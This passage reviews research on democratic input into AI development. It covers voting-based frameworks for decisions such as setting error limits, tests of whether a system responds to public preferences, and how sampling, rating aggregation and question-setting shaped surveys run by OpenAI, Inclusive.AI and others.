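All these exercises asked for public input on a model's replies, but developers make many decisions before a model writes any. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose treating each of these decisions as a separate voting problem. The decisions include whether to build a system, which data to use, how to label it, what to train the model to do, and whether to release it. For each one, the organisers have to specify the options, the form people's preferences take and the form the result should take.

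To authorise a hiring system, for example, people might first choose a small set of measures, such as its error rate and its bias against different groups. Choosing the measures is like electing a committee, so rules that ensure fair representation are suitable. People would then set a limit for each measure. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting these limits with methods based on the median.

Setting each limit separately can go wrong, just as separate votes on humour, emoji and slang did. Suppose three equally large groups must agree on the highest acceptable rates of three kinds of error. Each group insists on at most 1 per cent for the error that affects its own members and accepts up to 5 per cent for the other two. The median limit for each error is then 5 per cent. A system that makes each kind of error 5 per cent of the time meets all three limits, although no group would authorise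 it. Bachmann and colleagues describe choosing measures and limits together, with guarantees of fairness, as an open problem.

They also propose tests of whether a finished system responds to public input. In one test, the developers run the system with and without one group's stated preferences and check which reply the group prefers. If the group often prefers the reply that ignored its preferences, taking part has made it worse off. The framework doesn't yet include trials with the public.

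### Who takes part and who writes the questions

The people who answer these surveys aren't a random sample of everyone the results will affect. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. In the first Inclusive.AI study, 52 per cent of participants used an AI assistant almost every day, although the organisers had aimed to reach underserved groups. Conservatives and older people were underrepresented among Ali and colleagues' participants.

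Whose ratings are used can affect a model's behaviour. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated the same replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. The choice between keeping every rating and taking the majority's made more than twice as much difference. In this case, a developer who balanced the sample but ignored the combining rule would have missed the larger effect.

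A sample that matches the population may not be enough if a decision affects some people much more than others. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder and suggest that groups' weights may need to change from one stage to the next. They want the weights themselves to be set democratically, for example by a citizens' council with expert advice, but someone would first have to choose the council's members.

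Organisers also control the questions to different degrees. OpenAI wrote the prompts for its survey, generated the replies and supplied six criteria for each prompt. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. In the first Inclusive.AI study, the four options came from participants' discussions, but everyone then had to vote on the same four.

CoVal and Collective Constitutional AI both let participants add ideas. Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, where other people could vote on a new statement, so an idea the organisers had missed could gain wide support. In CoVal, only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. The formula could give that criterion a large weight even though nobody could tell whether other participants agreed with it.

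OpenAI also didn't ask its survey participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it lists this among the survey's limitations. People who ranked a blunt reply first might want bluntness in general, or they might only have liked that reply. Asking participants about the proposed rules in a second round would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.
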